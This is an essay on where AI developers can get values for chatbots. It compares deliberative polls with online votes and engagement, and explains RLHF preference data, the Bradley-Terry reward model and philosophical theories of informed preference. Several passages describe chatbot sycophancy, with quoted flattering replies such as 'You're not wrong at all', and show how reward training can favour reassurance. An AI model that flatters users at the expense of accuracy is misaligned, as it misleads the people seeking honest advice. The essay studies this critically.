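# Deliberated judgment and online sentiment as sources of values for AI systems

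## Two sources of evidence about what people want from AI

Companies that build AI systems have to decide how those systems should behave. Reasonable people disagree about much of that behaviour, including how candid a chatbot should be, what tone it should take and how readily it should take sides, so developers try to find out what people want. They can bring together a group that resembles the public, brief its members, let them argue and record what they conclude. Or they can use the votes, clicks, shares and ratings that people leave online in huge numbers, mostly for purposes that have nothing to do with AI.

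The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides alignment into a technical part (how to build values into a machine) and a normative part (which values to build in). Gabriel argues that no technique removes the normative part. A developer who trains a system on human behaviour still has to decide whose behaviour and which data to use.

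### Should a chatbot tell a user that the user is in the wrong?

A woman in the United States recently married a black man. Her family is racist, and she has told them nothing about him. Her husband expects her to tell them on her next visit. She would rather keep quiet, and she asks whether that would be wrong.

She asked this on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum with over 22 million subscribers where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who is at fault. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) reprints part of the thread. She could just as easily have asked a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists personal advice among the most common uses of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. If her account suggests she is at fault, should the chatbot tell her so?

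The forum reaches its verdict on her by voting on comments. Each commenter who judges the case uses one of five tags: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everyone is, no one is, or the case needs more information. Other users vote the comments up or down, and after 18 hours a bot gives the post the tag of the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes). In this thread the winning comment put the woman at fault, because her husband expected her to speak. Another commenter blamed only the family, and saw no duty to tell them if the couple agreed to keep quiet. The post's label records only the winning tag. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) points out that datasets made from the forum also often keep only the top comment's judgment or the majority's.

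The voters were judging her conduct, or perhaps just rewarding a well-written comment. Nobody asked them how a chatbot should talk to her, so a developer who concludes from the label that a good chatbot should tell her she is wrong is adding an inference. Cheng and colleagues, who use verdicts from this forum as a human baseline for chatbot replies, note that their human answers probably reflect prevailing American norms and do not offer them as a definition of ideal behaviour.

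The other source is a deliberative panel. One established format is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes its steps. Organisers draw a random, representative sample of citizens and survey their opinions. Participants receive balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small structured groups and question experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey again.

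Participants in those surveys rate general proposals. A 2023 poll on chatbots, with 393 participants in the United States, included proposals on whether chatbots should keep to friendly companionship and avoid romance, and whether they may use a person's emotional cues with that person's knowledge. The closest proposal to the woman's case that Hewitt and colleagues list is whether a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to respond in ways that some people find offensive. Organisers could add a proposal that a chatbot should tell users who ask that they are at fault when their own account suggests it. Participants might learn from the briefing that a chatbot gets only one side of a quarrel, and someone in a small group might bring up a user with a violent partner. They might end up supporting candour with exceptions. The developer would then have a general rule but still not know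 whether this woman ought to tell her family.

So voters on the forum judge a case without giving a rule, while panel members give only a rule. This difference causes much of the difficulty in comparing the two sources.

### Value specification: written principles and preference data

A value specification is whatever fixes, for an AI system, which behaviour counts as better. It comes in two main forms.

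One source is a written set of principles, which researchers often call a constitution. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a long one called the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and evaluates them against it. It contains hard rules, which no user can override, and defaults, which users can change. One default is to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Short examples pair a compliant reply with a violation. In one from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. The compliant reply leaves the decision with the user and asks when things began to change, while the violation begins "Honestly? Yes." Under the same version, the model should generally explain the context of moral questions, such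 as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance.

Careful readers of these passages could disagree about the right reply to the woman. Her question is a moral one, which favours neutrality, but a reply that only soothed her would be sycophantic. OpenAI concedes that written guidance has this limit and compares it to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case, so a working legal system also needs rulings on particular ones.

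The other form is preference data, a large collection of such particular judgments. Each record holds a prompt, two replies and which reply somebody judged better. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use these comparisons as a proxy because nobody can write human preferences down as a loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise.

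### How comparisons become behaviour

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, have it write more than one reply to each of many prompts, and collect choices between the replies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) quotes real chatbot replies that could form such a pair, written to people who asked whether they had been wrong. One begins "You're not wrong at all." Another grants that the person was not objectively wrong and adds, "but you did miss a social cue." In the woman's case, reply A might gently tell her that her husband has reason to feel hurt, and reply B might tell her that she has done nothing wrong.

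*On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture accompanying the book, shows that who chooses between A and B, and how, varies a good deal. Paid annotators work from pages of instructions. Users of a product choose between two replies shown side by side, or rate a single reply with a thumbs up or down. An early scale at the AI company Anthropic had eight points and no middle, so annotators had to favor one reply, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. Almost every developer then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected", so "A is far better" and "A is slightly better" become the same record.

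The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out one number, r, as the reply's score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives A about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, and the annotator chose A. The formula gives A only a 43% chance, so the fitting procedure adjusts the model to raise A's score relative to B's. It repeats this across the dataset until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

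Some of what the annotators thought is lost at this stage. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the best-fitting score gap is about 1, whether the other 27 minded A slightly or were appalled by it. Gaps also add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads a third reply by 1, A has to beat the third reply 88% of the time. But as Lambert notes, real preferences over complicated things can be circular. They also change with framing and over time. And a single score covers helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and whatever else swayed the annotator, so the record is the same whether someone picked B because it was kind or because it was short.

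In the last step the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. People see few of these replies; the reward model now stands in for the annotators. If annotators had tended to pick B for users in the woman's position, the trained chatbot would tend to reassure such users. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly, but the best known of them relies on the same formula.)

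Both a panel and online traces can supply either rules or comparisons. A panel could draft principles or label pairs, and a company could turn forum votes into pairs or distil a rule from thousands of verdicts. In practice the two forms mix, because annotators follow written instructions when they label pairs. Lambert thinks those instructions are what shapes the labels, and complains that outsiders can seldom check whether a finished model reflects them.

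### What people do, what they say, and what they judge after discussion

The woman in the earlier example could give a developer three conflicting records of what she wants, none of them false. A chatbot takes her side, and she keeps the conversation going and comes back the next evening. A survey asks her whether chatbots should be honest with people about their faults, and she ticks "yes". Later she spends a weekend on a panel, hears from a family therapist and from a man whose wife hid him from her parents, and decides that a chatbot should be blunt only with users who have asked for a verdict.

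Her return visit is engagement, which is measured behaviour towards content, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. A preference inferred from behaviour is a revealed preference. Her survey answer is a stated preference, which a person reports when asked. Her view at the end of the weekend is a considered judgment, or deliberated judgment, which a person holds after getting relevant information, time and exposure to opposing reasons. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns against reading too much into behaviour, because a click may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) expects open conflict between these kinds of evidence, since a commitment to reasoned justification and mutual respect may clash with a revealed preference for validation and for avoiding conflict.

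Gabriel's article has a longer list of things an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Informed preferences are those a person would have if they were rational and knew the facts, so nobody can observe them directly. A deliberating panel is an attempt to approximate them with real people over a few days. Even a perfect panel would provide only evidence about values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar argument about preferences in general, that people construct them from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target.

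Online votes are hard to place in these levels. An upvote on r/AmItheAsshole is an action, but it looks like an opinion about right and wrong. It is best described as an ambient signal, a sign of approval or attention that people give for other purposes and someone later interprets as a preference. A paid annotator's choice between A and B is a stated preference, usually made without discussion.

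Many studies compare only two of the three levels. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), for example, tests whether AI agents serve people better when they work from written instructions or from people's past choices. This compares stated with revealed preferences but leaves out deliberation. Deliberative polls compare answers before and after discussion but do not track what participants click on. Combining such results gives only weak evidence that panels work better than clicks, unless the studies asked about the same things. One study might find that stated preferences work better than clicks, and another that discussion improves stated opinions, but the first could concern people's wish for a calmer news feed and the second their opinions on carbon taxes, which are very different kinds of stated preference.

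### Six tests for comparing the sources

Panels' clearest advantage is representativeness, because organisers sample at random from the population whose views they want. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* acknowledges that the forum's users select themselves and represent neither Reddit nor the general public. Even with random sampling, though, the people who accept an invitation to a long discussion may differ from those who decline.

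Deliberative panels are better briefed than online forum voters, but their overall advantage in information is smaller than it looks. Stanford's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India, for which academics and civil-society groups vetted the briefing material for balance and accuracy. Online forum voters get no briefing and hear only the poster's side, but they know the details of an actual quarrel, which a panel voting on a general rule does not.

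A source is stable over time if the same people would give the same answer next month. The forum's bot fixes its verdict at 18 hours, but comment scores can change drastically afterwards. A panel's closing survey also records answers at a single moment, so their stability is also uncertain.

Ten thousand votes are ten thousand independent pieces of evidence only if the voters did not copy one another. On a ranked forum, earlier votes raise or lower a comment's position before later voters see it, and the resulting influence on later votes is known as herding. Panel members influence one another by design, so an analyst needs to find out whether reasons or social pressure swayed them. The analyst should probably also treat the small group, rather than the individual, as the independent unit.

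The online record covers far more cases than deliberated judgment does. The 2022 study drew on more than 100,000 dilemmas, while the 2023 chatbot poll contributed 34 proposals to the list that Hewitt and colleagues use. A general rule can cover many cases, but only after somebody interprets it. Online records also have gaps, because the forum's moderators prohibit posts about violence, revenge and reproductive autonomy. Gabriel adds that behaviour is informative only about choices people face, which leaves out emergencies and other rare situations where a mistake could matter most.

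*Habermolt* (2026) describes citizens' assemblies, in which a group chosen by lot studies an issue and agrees on recommendations, as expensive, slow to convene and able to engage only a small part of the population at a time. Votes and clicks already exist, so a developer with access to them pays mainly for storage and cleaning. Collecting new preference data can also be expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away, so a developer who finds a panel too expensive may already be spending heavily on quick judgments from annotators.

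## Arguments for and against preferring considered judgments

A developer who already has click data needs a reason to pay for a deliberative panel as well. Moral philosophers argued for relying on something like the panel's considered judgments long before chatbots existed, but economists have an established case for observing what people do.

### Rawls on which judgments to trust

The American philosopher John Rawls popularized the term "considered judgment". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which of our moral convictions are fit to build a theory on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists his three conditions for such convictions. The person must be capable of reaching the right answer, which includes being reasonably well informed. The circumstances must allow it, so the person should not be scared or upset (although a strong feeling may itself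 be evidence of what someone values). The person must also want the right answer and have nothing to gain or lose from what the answer is.

Voters on r/AmItheAsshole do better on this list than one might expect, because they have no stake in a stranger's marriage, but they are poorly informed. Panel members are briefed, but they may have more at stake if they use chatbots every day and would have to live with the rule.

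Rawls also proposed discarding hesitant judgments. That would remove a good deal of preference data, since a comparison form with no option for a tie collects hesitant choices along with firm ones. Some philosophers think the proposal goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, hesitant pull towards equality. If that person discards every hesitant judgment, they lose the ones that might have changed their mind.

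Considered judgments are only the starting point of Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgments and principles to each other until they agree. Suppose someone holds that a chatbot should never take sides between spouses. She then reads about a user whose husband hits her, and feels sure that the chatbot should side with the wife. She can limit the principle or give up her judgment about this case. In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, she would only adjust her principles to fit what she already thought. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed although he doubted that anyone could ever complete it, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and may revise any judgment she began with.

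The method therefore needs verdicts on cases as well as rules. A panel that approves a rule without trying it on awkward cases has done only part of what the method requires, as has a forum that judges thousands of cases without stating a rule. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* defends public opinion as a source of considered judgments about cases, on the grounds that philosophers' principles are more likely to influence their verdicts. This gives some support for collecting case verdicts from ordinary people, if those people meet Rawls's conditions. But even someone who meets them by being calm, informed and disinterested can be confident and badly wrong.

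### Informed and laundered preferences

Rawls was writing about right and wrong. A parallel tradition deals with what is good for a particular person. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces it to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if someone who fully knows two options prefers one of them, moral considerations aside, that option is better for that person. Sobel's examples show why actual desires seem inadequate. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be miserable. Someone else would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want to.

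Twentieth-century philosophers and economists developed this idea into "full-information" theories, which differ in how they improve on the actual person. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, uninformed person to want. Treating the informed self as an adviser avoids some odd results, such as concluding that a traveller has no use for a guidebook because a fully informed traveller wouldn't need one.

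A sadist can be well informed and still want to hurt people. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995) starts from the problem that utilitarians who look at satisfaction alone cannot distinguish a starving person who gets food from a sadist who gets his way. The usual remedy is to add rights that protect people from others' nastier preferences. Goodin considers this premature because a preference is more than a place in a ranking, and someone who examines what underlies it may be able to "launder" it before giving up on preferences altogether. An AI developer faces a similar choice between cleaning the preference data and adding hard rules that override it. Discussion may launder some preferences, since a panel member who enjoys seeing people humiliated will struggle to offer that to the group as a reason, but he may also keep quiet about it and vote the same way.

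James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, extends the idea from one person to a population. Most people have little incentive to study public questions, because one person's opinion hardly affects the outcome. Fishkin argues that if a good random sample does study and discuss a question, its conclusions show what the whole public would think under similarly good conditions. This argument depends on the quality of the sample and the conditions, and it doesn't show that the public's conclusions would be right.

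### The case for watching what people do

Economists have traditionally inferred what people prefer from what they choose, so they don't have to trust people's descriptions of themselves. This approach, called revealed preference, goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. If a person's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person provably behaves as though maximising some quantity, called utility.

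One argument for using online signals is that they can be more sincere than survey answers. A survey respondent can claim to value honest criticism without giving anything up, whereas a user who pays for a blunt chatbot, or spends an evening talking to it, has sacrificed money or time. This argument supports some online signals much more than others. An upvote takes about as little effort as ticking a box on a survey, so developers who rely on upvotes can't appeal to the economist's point that people show what they value by what they give up for it.

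Behaviour also draws on knowledge that people cannot put into words. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no central planner could collect it all. Someone may stop using a chatbot because its sympathy feels slightly off, yet be unable to explain this to a panel. Discussion gives more weight to reasons that people can articulate, and to people who articulate them well.

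The most serious objection to preferring considered judgments is that it can be paternalistic. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. A company that overrides its users in the name of their better selves can justify almost anything, especially if it never asks them. Full-information theorists share part of this worry. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, says the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the standards for judging a life should not be completely alien to the person living it.

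These are good reasons to take behaviour seriously, but nobody can read preferences off behaviour without an assumption about how people make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a striking result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018): choices alone, even with a bias towards simpler explanations, cannot rule out that someone is perversely pursuing what they least want. Researchers usually assume instead that people choose well but noisily:

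P(choosing c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models. The formula treats mistakes as random noise, which averages out in a large dataset. But many real mistakes, such as those caused by framing or an exaggerated fear of losses, lean in one direction, so collecting more data won't remove them.

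Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather model people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices that follow longer deliberation. That seems a reasonable compromise, but they concede much of the argument for considered judgment when they rank behaviour by how much thought went into it.

### How more engagement can mean less welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A kind host who refills it may be making things worse, although refilling a bowl of salad would be fine. Their mathematical model puts an online platform in the host's position. Its operators' sole aim is to make users happy, but they can see only what users do.

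In this model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control. With probability p, the content's "moreishness", the impulsive self reacts to the current item by moving straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, the content's "span". Until it has had enough, each item is worth v to it on average; after that, it gets nothing further from the session. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

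At first, then, the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still cannot leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each is a loss of W. Adding the two phases together gives:

Expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

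Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and it foresees the wasted time. If expected welfare is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

A higher p lengthens the session and lowers welfare. To see how far session length and welfare can diverge, suppose each item is worth 2 and the user's time is worth 1 per item.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
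|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

An analyst who sees only ten-item sessions cannot tell whether users are getting a benefit of 10 or none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform's managers can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. In the example, that setting is p = 5/6. The managers would see engagement rise steadily as they approached it, but the user would quit if they went any further.

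Moreish content may also be content people value, so the paper includes a case in which v rises with p. If v climbs from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 towards 1, welfare in the example peaks at about 6.5, when p is roughly 0.55. Up to that point, engagement is a good guide to welfare. Past it, engagement keeps growing while welfare falls, and the longest sessions again leave the user with nothing.

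Their more general theorem says that when the most engaging content differs from the best content, the engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Such padding can mislead the managers even about a user with no impulsive self. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

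So the model supports distrusting engagement under a certain condition, and only audits of real feeds can show how often that condition holds. In the model, users may stay for another item on impulse, but they decide on reflection whether to come back the next day, so if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. Suggesting a break is another test, because users who leave as soon as one is suggested were probably staying on impulse. A satisfaction survey can help interpret behavioural data, even if it is too small to replace them.

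The model's simplifications matter here. It assumes that users foresee their own weakness accurately and that the feed never changes their tastes. In practice, people also open apps on impulse, so a return visit is a less reliable signal than the model implies. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones, and its equations provide no support for that assumption.

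### Why should an idealised self have authority?

"Why Idealize?" (2005), by the philosopher David Enoch, challenges theories on which our desires make things good for us but only informed desires count. Sobel retells the paper's central analogy. We replace a watch's battery because we think there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right and there would be no reason to repair it. Similarly, if desires make things good, there seems to be no reason to correct them. Enoch concludes that defenders of these theories must either count actual desires, which gives absurd answers, or idealise and admit that they are trying to track something independent of desire.

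Sobel replied to Enoch with the example of a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers cleanse the tasters' palates and vary the order of the flavours to correct the tasters' impressions of the ice cream, and they can do this without any view about which flavour a taster ought to like. Similarly, someone who wants a thing under a false impression wants it as they imagine it, and information lets the desire respond to the thing itself. Enoch was unpersuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

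Developers have a reason to consult informed people whether or not there are facts about good chatbot behaviour that are independent of what people desire. If there are such facts, deliberation may help people identify them more accurately. If there are only desires, information helps people want things for what they are, rather than for what they mistakenly believe them to be. Enoch's argument does, however, undermine any claim that a panel's conclusion is correct simply because a panel reached it.

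Sobel's defence, however, supports direct experience at least as much as panel discussion, because it justifies whatever gives people an accurate sense of what an option would be like. A briefing booklet may do this poorly. Someone who has used a flattering chatbot for a month and then a candid one for a month is closer to Mill's competent judge than someone who has heard two experts argue about them.

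In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach unworkable. One of his objections was that nobody could have an accurate impression of all their possible first kisses, because after a few of them the next would no longer feel like a first. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who had absorbed so much information might have become someone else, whose preferences have no obvious authority over the original person. Both objections are strong against a theory that defines a person's good by total information, but weaker against a panel that compares four or five options. By 2009, Sobel considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available.

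Sobel also answers the objection that informed preferences are alien to the person. Visitors to a town ask locals with similar tastes where to eat, and nobody feels that the resulting preference belongs to someone else. But visitors can ignore the advice, so a default that users can switch off is much closer to a local's recommendation than a rule they cannot change would be.

### Preferences that have adapted to what is on offer

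Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they cannot have and do not notice why. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied similar ideas to people living in deprivation, who may report contentment because they have learned to expect little.

Preferences that have adapted to a bad environment are a problem for both online sentiment and deliberated judgment. Someone who has only ever used feeds full of quarrels may click on quarrels because the feeds offered little else. The same person may tell a panel, after a full briefing, that quarrels are what social media is for. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, people whose preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment have not become better informed, so it is unclear whether an AI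 system should serve their new preferences or their old ones. Giving them more facts may not undo the adaptation.

A mixed panel can help by bringing in people who have lived differently. Elster suggested testing whether the preference reverses when the missing option becomes available, since preferences that people acquire by learning usually don't reverse. A developer could run that test by giving users a real alternative for a few weeks and watching what they do.

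AI systems make the problem worse because they can cause the adaptation themselves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly through interaction. If so, a developer who checks only whether users are satisfied cannot distinguish a chatbot that serves wishes they already had from one that has led them to want what it provides.

### What a group concludes and what its members think

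A group that deliberates can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, a difficulty that private reflection does not raise. For example, three panel members might consider whether a chatbot should tell users that they are at fault. They agree that it should if and only if it can judge fairly from one side's account and users benefit from hearing the verdict. Ana accepts both premises, Ben accepts only the first, and Carla accepts only the second. Each premise wins by two votes to one, so a group that reasons from its agreed premises will endorse the rule. But if the members vote on the rule directly, Ben and Carla will defeat it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and neither voting procedure is clearly right.

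Deliberative polls partly avoid the problem because participants fill in their final surveys individually and never have to agree on a verdict. Citizens' assemblies are more exposed to it because their members do agree on recommendations. But the political theorist Cristina Lafont argues that if discussion changes participants' views a lot, many people who took no part will disagree with even a poll's results and not feel represented by them. Fishkin answers that the sample shows what those people would have concluded if they had deliberated. He would also publicise the participants' reasons and, if possible, let far more people deliberate. Those steps matter because predicting people's opinions, even accurately, is not the same as getting their consent.

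### If preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject an assumption that philosophers on both sides of the dispute over idealisation can share, that the goal is to satisfy some set of preferences. They point out that a preference is just an ordering of two options. It may record what someone tends to choose, what they like or what they judge best overall, but it leaves out the reason. One user might prefer a gentle reply because it is kind and another because it is vague, and their preferences will differ in the next case. A developer has to understand the values behind these preferences to predict how they will differ.

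Some options are also hard to rank. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good. A reward model has to give each a score anyway, and a system trained on those scores may steer people towards an option they have not chosen. Better information helps when people learn what they wanted all along, but not when they take up a new way of life and come to value different things.

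"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes replacing preferences with standards that fit an AI system's role. To be a good assistant, a general-purpose system should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, put the user's values ahead of passing requests, and refuse to harm others. The people a system affects should negotiate its standards, which can differ from one system to another. The paper calls this approach contractualist, after the tradition in moral philosophy that looks for principles nobody could reasonably reject.

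Some proponents of considered judgments think much existing training already relies on them, under a misleading name. Annotators who compare two replies for harmlessness are applying a standard, regardless of what they would enjoy reading. The difference matters because most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories, which doesn't settle whether a company should offer one. Majority voting can fail even when annotators are asked the right question. If most of them miss an antisemitic trope, the majority label will be wrong, so these proponents would sometimes give more weight to the people a harm affects most.

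This argument about what to ask people is persuasive, but somebody still has to find out which standards they accept. Panels are better for this than clicks because members can explain which standard they are applying and why. If a panel cannot agree, the paper suggests using norms that people would agree to hypothetically, but then somebody has to decide what absent people would accept under fair conditions. A developer who decides this alone is open to Berlin's complaint about impersonation. Asking a deliberating sample at least checks the guess against real people's views.

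## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies: before-and-after studies

Paying for a deliberating sample is worthwhile for a developer only if members' views change between arriving and leaving, since otherwise an ordinary survey would have been enough. If their views do change, the developer needs to know whether the discussion caused the change, and whether people were responding to good arguments or to group pressure.

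### How a deliberative poll works

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure through America in One Room, a poll on national politics held in Dallas in September 2019. A research organisation first recruits a stratified random sample by dividing the population into groups, for instance by age or region, and sampling randomly from each. The recruits answer a questionnaire before they see any material. Meanwhile, the organisers prepare a booklet with the strongest evidence for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee whose members disagree with one another checks it for balance.

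Participants then spend a long weekend together. The organisers assign them at random to small groups, which in Dallas averaged 13 people and kept the same members throughout. A moderator, trained not to hint at their own views, tries to cover all the arguments in the booklet. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who take different sides. Group discussions and expert panels alternate in 90-minute sessions. At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again in private. They never vote by show of hands, and nobody asks a group for a joint verdict.

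All this costs far more than posting everyone the booklet. Fishkin and colleagues justify the expense with earlier polls that measured the effect of the information separately from that of the rest of the process. In those polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

News and second thoughts can change answers too, so where possible organisers survey a control group at about the same two times, without the booklet or the discussion. They then estimate the effect of taking part as a difference in differences:

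effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

A 2023 poll on chatbots shows why the second bracket matters. German participants' average rating of chatbots that seem as human as possible without telling the user fell by 0.69, from 2.76 to 2.07 on a scale from 0 to 10. The controls' average fell by 0.50 over the same period, so the event accounts for a drop of only 0.19, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

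A citizens' assembly differs from a deliberative poll mainly in that it usually meets over several weekends and has to agree on recommendations. The assembly that studied British Columbia's voting system in 2004 had about 160 members. Because members draft and amend the text, they can propose a rule the organisers had not thought of, whereas participants in a deliberative poll can only rate the proposals in front of them. The drawbacks are that members must reach agreement in front of one another and that it is harder to work out what they would have concluded without meeting.

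### America in One Room

The Dallas poll brought together 526 registered voters, 523 of whom finished, and had a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the 0-to-10 scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most members of each party leaned the same way as its most extreme members. The table gives average ratings for four of the 26.

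| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the controls. On refugees, they moved closer even though Democrats moved further from the middle of the scale, because Republicans crossed it. Support among Democrats for the bond for newborns, which a Democratic presidential candidate had put at the centre of his campaign, fell from 62% to 21%, so participants were evidently doing more than following their party. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals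 that had been less divisive to begin with.

People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 polarised proposals. Some of this movement was to be expected, since people at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the effect remained significant on all 26 after comparison with the controls. Participants also felt more warmly towards the other party. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the controls' ratings hardly changed.

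Most of these changes had faded ten months later, when Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again for *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* They combined the polarised items into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants had moved 1.17 points to the left over the weekend, but at the follow-up they were only 0.34 points to the left of where they began. Across the issues, the lasting effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for the controls. The warmer feelings had also faded.

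One difference appeared just before the 2020 election, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 among controls. The follow-up attributes this to a "civic awakening" among participants, who followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions. But the controls were somewhat more conservative and less educated from the start, so part of the 24-point difference probably existed before the weekend in Dallas. A statistical model that allowed for such characteristics still underestimated support for Biden, mainly among participants with middling scores, so the weekend probably had some effect.

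Fishkin and colleagues do not think that fading undermines public consultation, because the point is to learn what people conclude while the arguments are fresh. That seems partly right, since someone who forgets an argument has not rejected it, and these participants went home to an unusually bitter campaign. But a chatbot that follows the weekend's conclusions will also serve people who never took part in such a weekend and participants who have since returned to their earlier views. To help separate forgetting from reconsidering, a follow-up survey could show participants both sets of answers and ask which they stand by.

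### Does discussion push groups to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had given reasons to expect the opposite of what happened in Dallas. His "law of group polarization" is that members of a deliberating group tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear favour that side. People also compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in.

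David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie demonstrated the effect in Colorado in 2005. They put about 60 people into small groups, each drawn entirely from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, and asked them to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In private answers afterwards, the Boulder participants were more liberal than before and the Colorado Springs participants were more conservative. Disagreement within the groups had also shrunk.

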